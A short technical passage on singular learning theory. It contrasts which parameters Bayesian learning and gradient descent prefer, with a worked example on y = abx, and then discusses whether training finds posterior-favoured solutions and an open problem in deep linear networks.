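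The two kinds of learning can also prefer different parameters. For y = abx with zero truth, the Bayesian posterior slowly shifts towards the crossing at the origin as n grows. Gradient descent on K = a²b² with very small steps follows

da/dt = −2ab², db/dt = −2a²b,

which keeps a² − b² constant. Starting from (0.8, 0.6), it ends at about (0.53, 0). It approaches the origin only from starting points with |a| = |b|, which a random start almost never satisfies.

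Gradient noise may bring training closer to Bayesian learning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* notes that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a tempered posterior. But the paper uses λ only to determine which solution a Bayesian would prefer, and treats when training moves to that solution as a separate question about the optimizer.

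Wang and Murfet assume that training finds the solutions that the posterior favours, and call this "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Their bracket experiments provide some evidence for it, since changes designed with the posterior in mind had the predicted effect on networks trained by gradient descent.

Levine proposes looking for a proof in deep linear networks, because their learning coefficients and the path of gradient descent both have explicit formulas. Starting from small weights, such a network learns one component of its target at a time and pauses near a saddle point of the loss before each new component. The open problem is to define a suitable learning coefficient at these saddle points, where the usual volume does not shrink to zero, and to determine whether this coefficient rises each time the loss falls.
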